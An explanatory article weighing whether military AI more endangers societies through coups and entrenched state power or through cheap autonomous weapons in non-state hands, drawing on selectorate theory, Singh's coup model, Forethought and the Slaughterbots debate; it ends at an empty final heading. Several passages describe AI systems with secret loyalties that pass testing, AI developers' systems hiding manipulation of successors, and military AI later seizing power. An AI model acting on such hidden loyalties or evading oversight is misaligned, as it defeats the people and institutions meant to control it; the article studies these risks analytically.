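# Military AI: is concentrated state power a larger risk than armed systems in the hands of non-state groups?

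## The two dangers and what it means to call one larger

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting surveillance footage to choosing missile targets. Two fears about it concern who commands the weapons. In the first, a president controls a large fleet of armed drones that a few dozen technicians can launch, and can send it against a parliament or a crowd of protesters without any soldier's consent. In the second, a militia uses its own autonomous drones to attack a rival town, an airport or the national army. It is hard to say which danger is larger, in good part because "larger" can mean different things.

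Governments are already buying the kind of equipment that the fear of concentrated state power depends on. The US Department of Defense declared in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, has more than 300 AI projects under way and in September announced a new command for autonomous weapons, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The worry is what a later leader could do with these systems, and it doesn't require suspecting a plot today. On the second danger, according to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before a November 2026 conference in Geneva that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become easier for armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain unless states prohibit them.

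### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the steps. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. None of these steps requires AI. A landmine is an autonomous weapon. So are the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, when used in some modes. A drone that only navigates by itself is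 not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that recommends targets to an officer.

A *remotely piloted drone* is an uncrewed vehicle whose targeting and firing a human controls from a distance. In *Robots in war*, an article for the World Economic Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) described how to turn one into an autonomous weapon by replacing the human with something like chess-playing software and adding a self-driving car's vision system so that the drone can find its way and recognise targets. The difference matters to both fears because each remotely piloted drone needs a human operator, whom the president has to persuade and the militia has to recruit and train.

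Actual weapons are harder to classify as autonomous or not. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the Altius as a weapon that could be autonomous but that its users reportedly do not operate that way. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had acted fully autonomously against retreating forces in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

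A weapon's autonomy can be judged by what it can do or by what its owners let it do. The Pentagon and the ICRC (2026) use nearly identical words to define an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage" targets without further intervention, but *Just Security* finds that the users' choices matter as much as the engineering. Government experts who meet under a UN weapons convention settled on capability. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Before the adoption, he had told delegates that the purpose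 a system was designed for makes no difference, according to the UN's automatic transcript of that session.

For a question about misuse, what a system can do is a better test than the rules for its use. A rule that an operator must approve each strike works only while the person in command chooses to follow it. An officer planning to seize power can drop the rule if the software allows strikes without approval, and a militia that steals the drone has no obligation to follow it.

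Another complication is how specifically a human must identify a target. On the chair's reading, a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation, such as "that column of tanks", and inside it if they name a category, such as "any tank", and leave the machine to find members. In a harder case from *Just Security*, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a column that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the column has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the column, it is no longer clear that a human chose them.

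### How each danger could come about

*Power concentration* means a small group gaining or keeping control of one or more states without the checks that others could once impose. One route is a *coup*, an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, such as an officer who surrounds the capital with the drones he controls. In a *self-coup*, the person seizing power already holds office, such as a president who loses an election and sends drones to close the parliament. A government already in power can also use the same machines for repression, to stop anyone from removing it. An *automated force* is an army or police force in which machines do most of the work that soldiers or officers did. It makes each route easier because it leaves few people who could engage in *refusal*, which means declining, delaying or sabotaging an order.

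The head of a company that supplies the software is hard to classify because they are partly inside the state and partly outside it. They can reasonably be treated as an insider where the government has given the firm control of its military systems. The firm might also have built in a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The machines could then follow lawful orders for years before anyone noticed. *Entrenchment* occurs when a seizure of power, by any route, becomes very hard to reverse.

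A *non-state armed group* is an organised group that uses force and is not part of a recognised state, such as a militia, a terrorist organisation or a cartel. The danger from such groups grows with *proliferation*, the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to actors who did not have them. A group can build autonomous weapons or buy them on the open or black market. It can also receive them through *state transfer*, when a government supplies weapons, parts or know-how, or acquire them by *capture*, taking control of someone else's weapons physically or through their software.

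These lists overlap more than they seem to. A colonel who breaks into the control software of his own country's drones has captured them and is also staging a coup. A government that arms a friendly militia to crush the opposition is using a state transfer for repression. Anyone counting cases has to decide how to classify these, and that decision can change how the two dangers rank.

Early warnings about autonomous weapons named both dangers together. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that states could use lethal robots to suppress domestic enemies and demonstrations, and that cartels or private individuals could intercept the robots and turn them on the state or on civilians. He passed on a remark that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état". That obedience would protect a ruler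 from coups, but it would also remove the army's ability to stop him. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by thousands of AI researchers, warned that such weapons would sooner or later reach terrorists, dictators who want better control of their people, and warlords who want to carry out ethnic cleansing.

Russell's article followed in January 2016. He wrote that autonomous weapons, because a few people could deploy a great many, would tip the balance of power from legitimate states towards "terrorists, criminal organizations, and other non-state actors". He added that the weapons are well suited to repression, since no one can bribe them or beg them for mercy. It seems a little odd that the same weapons would both weaken states and strengthen governments, but both could be true if a government loses power relative to armed rivals while gaining power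 over unarmed citizens. Russell also raised both dangers when he spoke to Business Insider about the open letter, comparing the weapons to Kalashnikovs, which warlords and guerrillas use to terrorise populations and governments use to oppress their own people.

No one says in these passages which danger is worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which covers AI in general, distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by those in power. It calls for a balance between the two but does not rank them either. Diplomats have mostly argued about how armies may lawfully use autonomous weapons in war. The ICRC's 2025 paper expressly excludes proliferation and the use of such weapons in law enforcement, which together cover most of what matters for either danger.

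### Four measures of size

Someone who calls one danger larger may mean any of four things. The first is *likelihood*, the chance that the event happens within some period. This depends heavily on how the event is defined, since a drone attack that kills one person is much more likely than one that kills a thousand.

*Severity* is how much harm the event does. It is hard to compare across the two dangers because the harms differ in kind. An attack does harm mainly by killing and injuring people. A seizure of power may kill few people and still deprive a whole population of elections, courts and free speech. To compare them, a person has to judge how many deaths would be as bad as a decade without self-government, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

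*Reversibility* concerns whether a society can recover afterwards. Deaths are permanent in either case, but a society that has suffered an attack usually keeps its government, police and press, and can use them to respond. After a successful seizure of power, the people who would put things right have lost the means to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that authoritarian regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of a dictator, and that AI could keep a regime in power through such moments. *How soon* the danger arrives also matters. A threat that is due next year leaves less time to prepare than one that can't arrive until an army automates. That is a reason to work on the earlier threat first, but it doesn't make that threat larger. Forecasts of the later threat will also be less reliable.

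### A worked example

Risk analysts usually combine likelihood and severity into an expected loss, the average harm per year that one should anticipate:

expected yearly loss = number of actors × yearly chance per actor × harm per event

An actor here is a group or state that is able to carry out the act in question. Terrorists planted bombs and generals seized palaces long before anyone automated a weapon, so the formula should include only the chance that the new technology adds. Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly about engineered pathogens, taking the chance of a catastrophe to be proportional to the number of people with the skills and access. That step is open to question because it assumes that newcomers are on average as dangerous as those who already had the ability. As a technology gets easier, many of the newcomers may have no wish to use it.

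The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose 50 armed groups could each mount a serious attack with autonomous drones, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. We would then expect 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 attacks a year, or one every two years. Suppose also that 3 states have forces automated enough for someone to seize power with them, and each has a 1% chance of such a seizure in a given year. We would then expect 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 seizures a year, or about one every 33 years. Since 0.5 / 0.03 is about 17, a seizure of state power is the larger risk only if it does more than about 17 times as much harm as an attack. If an attack kills 100 people, the seizure would have to do more harm than about 1,700 deaths.

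A regime does harm for as long as it lasts, but this calculation counts the harm of a seizure all at once. If the regime lasts 30 years, it is the larger risk once its average yearly harm exceeds about 0.56 times the harm of one attack (16.7 divided by 30). In the example, that is about 56 deaths a year, or whatever loss of freedom one thinks equally bad.

Reversibility affects this calculation by determining how long a regime lasts. If a regime has a fixed chance of falling each year, its average duration is one divided by that chance, so 10 years at 10% and 50 years at 2%. The yearly harm it must do to match the armed groups falls from 1.7 attacks' worth in the first case to a third of an attack in the second. The average can also depend mostly on rare, long-lived regimes. If nine seizures in ten collapse after a year and the tenth lasts a century (invented numbers again), the average is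 10.9 years, and the single long-lived regime accounts for more than nine tenths of the total years. Two people who agree about everything else will therefore reach very different answers if one thinks entrenchment is impossible and the other gives it a one-in-ten chance.

Other changes have the opposite effect. If the groups can attack from today but no state will have a sufficiently automated force for ten years, then the next twenty years bring 10 expected attacks and 0.3 expected seizures. A seizure would then have to be 33 times as harmful as an attack, rather than 17 times, to be the larger danger. An attack that starts a war can also do harm for decades. Nobody knows how many actors there will be on either side, and having 30 capable states instead of 3 would lower the threshold from 17 times to less than twice.

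The formula also does not show how bad the worst years could be. If one supplier equips twenty groups in the same month, the long-run average may not change, but the attacks come close together, which is worse for hospitals and police forces that could have coped with them one at a time.

Nobody can look these inputs up, so estimates have to draw on theory about soldiers and cheap weapons, the historical record of violence by states and armed groups, and what each side deploys today. Security tests and incidents, expert judgement, and experience with existing rules can narrow the estimates further, but none of them measures the chance of an event that has not yet happened.

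## Why replacing soldiers with machines could concentrate power

A ruler who wants to close a parliament needs soldiers to go to the building, police to hold the streets around it, and officials to keep paying both. Any of them could refuse, so rulers have to keep many people on their side. The theoretical worry about automated forces is that they could do the same work without having to be won over.

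### Why rulers need supporters

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow formalized this dependence as *selectorate theory* in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's essential backers. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy it is roughly enough voters to win an election, and in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

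A leader can reward supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as cash or government contracts, or with public goods that everyone receives, such as roads and courts. The better buy depends on how many supporters he needs. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 5 million supporters, he can give each only $200, and they would probably prefer a better hospital system.

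Supporters who defect to a rival also risk being dropped once the rival is in power. If 100,000 people could fill the 1,000 places in the coalition, a defector has about a 1% chance of a place in the next one, so he has good reason to stay loyal even if the ruler pays him modestly. If only 2,000 people could fill those places, his chance is 50%, and the ruler has to pay more to keep him.

Automation fits this theory because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs. A president with 200,000 soldiers has to keep most of them willing to serve. If he replaced them with a drone fleet, he would mainly have to satisfy the technicians who run it, and he would have less reason to spend money on everyone else.

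The technicians who run an automated force may be hard to replace, however. If only forty people can run the fleet and the ruler needs thirty of them, a technician who defects has a good chance of a job under the next ruler, so he can demand a lot from the current one. In selectorate theory, much the same reasoning applies to juntas and monarchies, whose leaders draw a small coalition from a small pool. A ruler with an automated force would depend on very few people but might need them badly, at least until he could automate their jobs too.

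### How soldiers decide whether to obey

Selectorate theory treats support as something a leader buys. But a soldier ordered to surround the parliament has a more immediate problem, because he doesn't know what the other soldiers will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh focuses on this problem in *Seizing Power* (2014), his book on military coups. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and coups, summarised the book in an August 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

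According to Singh, hardly anyone in an army wants to fight fellow soldiers, so each unit tries to end up on the winning side. That makes a coup a *coordination problem*, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Even a unit that dislikes the government will stay in barracks if everyone expects the army to remain loyal, because it can expect other units to arrest it for joining the plot. The same unit will go along with the plot if everyone expects the plotters to win. Either expectation sustains itself once it is widely shared, and the plotters' main task is to convince the army that they will win.

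Coup plotters often seize radio stations so they can announce that the senior generals are with them and that the old government has fallen. People are more likely to believe this than a claim that the whole country has always supported the plotters. Troops outside important buildings and the silence of everyone who might have objected make the announcement credible. Plotters also commonly call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone speaks up.

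A minority can win a coup as long as the majority doesn't know that it is a majority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, notes that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

An automated unit controlled by a coup plotter moves on his command, regardless of who seems likely to win or what the radio is broadcasting. It gives him force of his own, which he can also point to when he tells human units that the coup has already succeeded.

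### A model with twenty units

Some invented numbers help to show how much difference this could make. Suppose an army has 20 units and a plotter needs 15 of them. Each unit decides independently and complies with probability 0.6. On average 12 units will comply, which is three too few, though the plotter may be lucky. The chance that at least *m* out of *n* units comply is

chance = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n

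where *p* is each unit's probability of complying and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of *n*. With n = 20, m = 15 and p = 0.6, the chance is about 13%.

Suppose machines replace ten of the units and are certain to comply. The plotter then needs only five of the ten human units and will get six on average, so his chance of success rises to about 83%. With 15 automated units, he doesn't need any human unit, and success is certain. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an army whose soldiers are much less willing to join a coup.

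| Automated units | Human units the plotter needs | Chance if each complies with probability 0.6 | Chance if each complies with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 10 of 15 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 83% | 15% |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

In the law-abiding army, a coup that relies on people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding. Automating half the units raises the chance to 15%, about 3,500 times as high. The country whose soldiers protected it best against a coup therefore loses the most protection when it replaces them with machines.

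This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that units decide independently. If Singh is right, that assumption is false, because each unit's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. At the opposite extreme, the human units either all comply or all refuse, with a 0.6 chance that they comply. The plotter then has a 60% chance of success with no automation. His chance is still 60% with ten automated units, because he needs five human units and they all make the same choice. Automation doesn't improve his chance until fifteen units are automated and he no longer needs any human ones.

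Reality is presumably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the army believes the coup will succeed. Each human unit complies with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the average is still 0.6. The plotter then has about a 49% chance of success with 20 human units and about 58% if ten of them are automated, a much smaller increase than the one from 13% to 83%. But automation could also change what the army believes. If seeing ten obedient units in the capital raises the chance that the army expects the coup to succeed from 50% to 90%, the plotter's chance of success rises to about 91%.

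The threshold of 15 units is also too rigid, because it treats a unit that stays in barracks the same as one that fights back. Davidson told Filan that secretly loyal systems making up 10% of an AI force could be enough, provided the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. That would be two units in an army of 20.

Machines may well act together even more than soldiers do, since many of them could run the same software. The model assumed that they always comply, but they could all fail to comply at once, for instance if the software blocks any order to attack the legislature. Let *q* be the probability that ten automated units carry out the plotter's order. He fails if they don't, because he then has at most ten human units. If they do, he has the 83% chance from the table, assuming again that the human units decide independently. His overall chance is 83% of *q*, which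 is below the original 13% whenever *q* is less than about 15%. An army of machines that reliably blocked unlawful orders would be harder to misuse than an army of people. Whether automation makes a coup easier therefore depends heavily on whose orders the machines follow and who decides that.

### Three ways to gain control of the machines

Forethought identifies three developments that could give a few people control of the machines: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

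The simplest way to concentrate power with military robots is to make them openly loyal to the head of state. Davidson and his co-authors describe a scenario in which tension with a rival power leads a government to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots obey some unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because military systems will face a lot of scrutiny. But they worry that a determined leader with real authority could overcome that scrutiny, especially in a crisis when the army wants the machines quickly.

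Current military AI is designed to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for ensuring its use is legal. Removing the operator also removes this legal check unless someone builds one into the machine, which is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires. The machine may lack the context to judge, or its commander may give it false reports. A leader with good AI advisers could also search for an argument that satisfies the machine's rules, such as a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

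Secret loyalties could arise earlier, inside the company that makes the AI. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, and he tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys weapons produced this way. Even thorough testing by the army may miss the manipulation, because it happened years before and the systems may be good at passing tests. The first step is the hardest, since other AI systems or the remaining employees could notice it. Once the systems doing the development work are compromised, they would help hide what follows.

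A system with a secret loyalty in this sense would work flexibly towards someone's interests, even in situations that its maker never foresaw. This goes beyond a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that triggers a particular behaviour when the system receives a rare input. Forethought judged in April 2025 that researchers could still train AI to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and that it would be hard for anyone to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed.

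Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI with superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This could happen if very few organisations can afford to build the best systems, or if one of them uses AI to speed up its own research and advances faster than the others. It could also happen within a company that withholds dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, if its chief executive, or a head of state citing national security, demands unrestricted use.

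People with such access could hack machines that the army has already deployed, disabling some and taking over others. If one company's AI had designed most of those machines, a few shared flaws might make most of them vulnerable. The same people could also build up a force in secret. Raising a private army today takes many people and a lot of time, so a government would notice. AI that could design weapons and run factories without human workers would make the process faster and easier to hide. A secret build-up is the only one of Forethought's military routes that doesn't require the state to automate its own army first.

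The three can also combine. In another scenario, an official called Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. They secretly make every later system loyal to him as well. No outside body has good enough AI to detect the manipulation, and the armed forces deploy drones and tanks built on these systems. When Reeves disagrees with the president about a foreign conflict, he sends combat robots to surround the White House. The story is fictional and depends on a long series of failures by other people, but it shows how AI systems openly loyal to the head of one project could secretly build the same loyalty into systems used elsewhere.

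### How it could happen in an established democracy

Mature democracies rarely experience military coups. In Singh's terms, their soldiers expect one another to remain loyal to the constitution, which gives each soldier another reason to remain loyal. Davidson thinks that American military personnel hold this expectation very strongly and would give little help to a president who wanted to carry out a self-coup.

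In the scenario he described to Filan, relations with China are tense and the United States is rushing to deploy military AI. The president makes a reasonable-sounding argument that the machines should obey the commander-in-chief, and that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Opponents point out that this would let the president stage a coup. But he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him, and he gets his way. This plan doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because anyone can see that a loyal robot army could be used to seize power.

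The coup might not happen on any one day that people could identify. The president would have good reason to use little force, since he benefits if people still regard his government as legitimate. He would ignore one restriction and then another. When protesters arrived, he would use drones to disperse them, which soldiers might have refused to do. Officials who objected would lose their jobs or go to prison, and it would gradually become clear that nobody could stop him.

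American law might not forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which separates and limits control over the military. But the framers did not anticipate robot armies, and he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would make one illegal.

After a coup, a ruler still needs the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI would weaken this constraint as well, because a ruler could answer a strike by automating the strikers' jobs. He could eventually replace even the people who helped him take over, so that what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition would keep shrinking after the coup. A government that gets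 most of its money from taxing AI companies could also have less need of a prosperous population, much as governments with large oil revenues can become less accountable to their citizens.

### Which steps need more capable AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that all three of their risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than existed at the time. They meant systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. They thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but acknowledged broad disagreement.

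Even machines without intelligence pose some of this danger. A few technicians could send a drone fleet against a parliament as long as the drones followed their commands.

Drones like these are poor at most of what comes next, though. They can destroy a ministry but can't run it, search houses, guard prisoners or escort a judge out of a courtroom. A plotter who has only drones still needs people on the ground, so he falls in the upper rows of the table. The lower rows require robots that can do nearly everything a soldier does.

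The other mechanisms are further away. Existing methods could produce a simple backdoor, but a flexible secret loyalty that survives serious testing would be much harder to build. A secret robot army would require AI that can automate weapons research and manufacturing. Running a whole economy without willing workers is the hardest step, and the chance of holding power permanently depends heavily on it.

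### Engineers, central command and rival forces

One objection is that machines now depend on people to repair, refuel and rearm them, and those people could refuse, as soldiers could. A strike by mechanics, for example, would eventually ground a drone fleet.

Engineers who could refuse to maintain the machines are a better safeguard against a long dictatorship than against the coup that begins it. Seizing a capital can take hours or days, and a plotter could fuel and arm the machines beforehand under cover of an exercise. Holding a country takes years, so the machines would need continued maintenance. Engineers may also know less about what they are contributing to than a soldier who can see the crowd he is ordered to fire on, because a mechanic who replaces a drone's rotor may have no idea where the drone is going.

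People who expect very advanced AI reply that robots will do the mechanics' work too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a rough calculation of how quickly this could become profitable. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, and a robot could work around five times as many hours as an employee. If it could replace a worker on $50,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes that the robot can do the job, which is most of what is in dispute. Even if it can, high-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, so the ruler would still need people for some time.

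If the whole fleet takes orders from one control centre, a single technician could stop the coup by disabling the centre. With an army of people, hundreds might have to refuse orders before the coup failed. A cautious ruler would want backup centres, but each would need staff who could also refuse.

A plotter who takes over a machine force's only control centre gets the entire force at once. Forethought has a similar worry about governments that buy all their AI from one supplier, which would be a single point of failure and might be the only organisation with enough expertise to check its own products. Switching the machines off may not save the government, because they could no longer defend it and a plotter with a few loyal units could still win.

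Dividing automated forces between rival commanders seems to address the problem more directly. If two commanders each control ten automated units and the plot requires 15, the plotter again needs another person's consent. Davidson and his co-authors agree that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities.

For this to work, the forces have to be actually independent. They can't share a software flaw that would let one attack defeat both, and they can't both obey the president if they are meant to check the president. The commanders also face Singh's coordination problem. One may prefer to stand aside rather than start a war between machines, and a plotter would encourage that. A government could program each fleet to attack automatically if the other moved on the capital, but then a false alarm might start the fighting.

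It is also uncertain whether there will be enough rival AI developers to equip independent forces. Forethought expects their number to fall, because the cost of developing a leading system was growing about 2.5-fold a year and governments may centralise the work. It also reports evidence to the contrary. A dataset of the most expensive AI models includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after 2020. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling about threefold a year, which helps competitors catch up. Forethought considers these reasons weaker overall, but this is a judgement about a fast-changing industry.

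### Could AI make autocrats less secure?

The argument so far assumes that rulers can rely on their machines. The legal theorist Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term.

Veitch argues in part that authoritarian states govern largely by threatening people, and an AI agent can't be threatened with prison. It can also copy itself or move across a border. It can only simulate loyalty to a nation or a party, so a regime that depends on loyal servants can't count on it. Veitch also expects economic trouble. Authoritarian governments often justify themselves by delivering growth, and AI could deliver growth while leaving many citizens redundant and resentful.

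Veitch's objection about loyalty is weaker than it appears. A ruler only needs a drone to carry out his orders, which ordinary weapons do without feeling any devotion. Veitch is also writing about autonomous software agents in general, not armed robots, and his argument is legal and philosophical, with no data on how regimes fare. His objection is stronger if the machines have goals that their makers failed to detect. A sensible ruler would not arm a system he knew to be unreliable, but he might arm one that had behaved well in every test.

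Forethought accepts that unreliable military AI systems used in a coup could later take power for themselves. The coup might still succeed for a while, so the systems' unreliability would do more to shorten the ruler's time in power than to prevent the coup. He would be insecure, but citizens would not get their government back when the systems replaced him.

It is harder to assess how much workers who lose their jobs to machines would threaten a ruler. Veitch sees them as a danger to the regime, while Davidson and his co-authors think workers lose much of their power once machines can do their jobs. Both could be right at different stages. While a ruler still needs people to maintain the machines and keep the economy running, those people would resent mass unemployment and have some means to act on it. If he ever stops needing them, they would still resent it, but a strike would no longer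 hurt him.

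## Why cheap autonomous weapons could empower small groups

A militia leader, like a president who wants to close a parliament, has to find people willing to fight, pay them, and keep them from defecting. Machines that fight without soldiers would help both of them, and might help the militia leader more because he starts with far fewer people.

### A million rifles and a million drones

The best-known version of this idea comes from Stuart Russell, who calls a weapon *scalable* if a user can increase its impact just by having more of it. He pointed out in 2016 that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need roughly a whole nation-state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,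 he compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task for each one.

The argument applies only to large numbers of weapons. Russell told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, since human pilots would be more effective for the time being, but that tens of thousands of drones would have to be autonomous. Five years later, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell guessed that small numbers of home-made weapons, piloted or autonomous, might raise the civilian casualties of an atrocity from tens to hundreds, while swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. The exception he mentions is assassination, where autonomy helps even a group with few drones because they don't need a radio link that defenders could jam or trace.

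Russell concludes that these are weapons of mass destruction. The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, replied that small anti-personnel weapons of this kind are not clearly on a par with them. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, calculated that one $30 drone for each of ten billion people would cost $300 billion, more than any terrorist group has, even if every drone worked perfectly and delivery were free. Turchin thought drones would become a global catastrophic risk only under several conditions, including a price below $1 each and defences that lag behind. But a weapon can kill thousands of people without posing a global catastrophic risk.

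"A few people" is also probably an underestimate, because somebody has to buy, store, check and transport the machines. If one person could get 100 drones ready in a day, to use an invented figure, ten people would need ten days for 10,000 drones and almost three years for a million. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but a small group that wanted a million drones would have to automate most of the other work too.

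### Hardware, software and attribution

For autonomous weapons to empower small groups, they have to save labour and be cheap, their software has to be easy to copy, and the attackers have to avoid being identified and get past defences.

Small, cheap drones have been limited in range and in the computing they can carry. The $30 models that Turchin found on sale in 2018 flew for about ten minutes and could travel a kilometre or two, so anything that carried them near a distant target would cost more than the drones. In 2022, according to Russell, only relatively large quadcopters, about 50 cm across, could carry the computing and power needed for full autonomy, though he expected special-purpose chips to remove this limit. Military aircraft cost far more. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports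 that the maker of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat aircraft, claimed a price of $2 million to $5 million each, which is low for an air force but high for most militias.

The case is strongest for software. Russell wrote that commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person, and that once someone had adapted the code to kill, stopping its spread would be impractical. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think restricting software and chips would be futile. Most of the underlying software is open source, and engineers with the right skills work all over the world. The onboard computer of one American swarming aircraft had about a fiftieth of the performance needed to trigger US export controls in 2023.

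Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military training data to be the main limit on what small groups can build. A militia can download a general-purpose program that recognises vehicles, but it can't easily collect enough battlefield footage to make that program reliable. It wouldn't need the footage if somebody leaked a system that an army had already trained, which is why the researchers would rather protect trained systems and military data than restrict research. A group that wanted to kill indiscriminately might not need a reliable weapon. Russell told Crowder that a weapon of this kind would be good enough if it worked half the time.

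Attribution matters because a government can deter attackers only if they expect it to identify and punish them. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) lists the difficulty of attribution among the risks of autonomous weapons. An autonomous drone has no pilot to arrest. However, a group that buys parts for ten thousand drones deals with more suppliers and leaves more records than one that buys parts for ten, so a large attack may be easier to trace. Many terrorist groups also claim responsibility for their attacks. Difficulty identifying attackers probably matters more for assassinations, and for states that want to deny arming a militia, than for the mass attacks that worry Russell most.

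### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film of almost eight minutes developed from an outline by Russell. In the film, the chief executive of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies to the person and kills them with an explosive charge. The weapons soon reach terrorists, and mass killings follow. Russell told Crowder that he had struggled to explain the risk to officials. One senior defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world, which was not what he feared.

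Paul Scharre answered the following month in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which carries the opening of his article, calls the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

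Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the central part of his case. Scharre wrote that the film assumes four things:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

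Scharre conceded, though, that nobody could keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons away from terrorists, any more than they could keep cars away from people who drive them into crowds. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that, according to colleagues who work on drones, students could build, as a class project, a weapon that finds and kills an individual. He also said that the Swiss government had made some as a test and that they worked. So both men expected small numbers of these weapons to spread. They disagreed about large numbers, which a group could probably get only from a government or a company that had already mass-produced them.

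Russell, Max Tegmark and two other co-authors published a rebuttal in 2018. According to Turchin, they argued that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies, that defending against drones isn't easy, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them in a coordinated attack. Russell had earlier told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make but a treaty has kept anyone from mass-producing them, and he thought a treaty could do the same for autonomous weapons.

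### What has happened since

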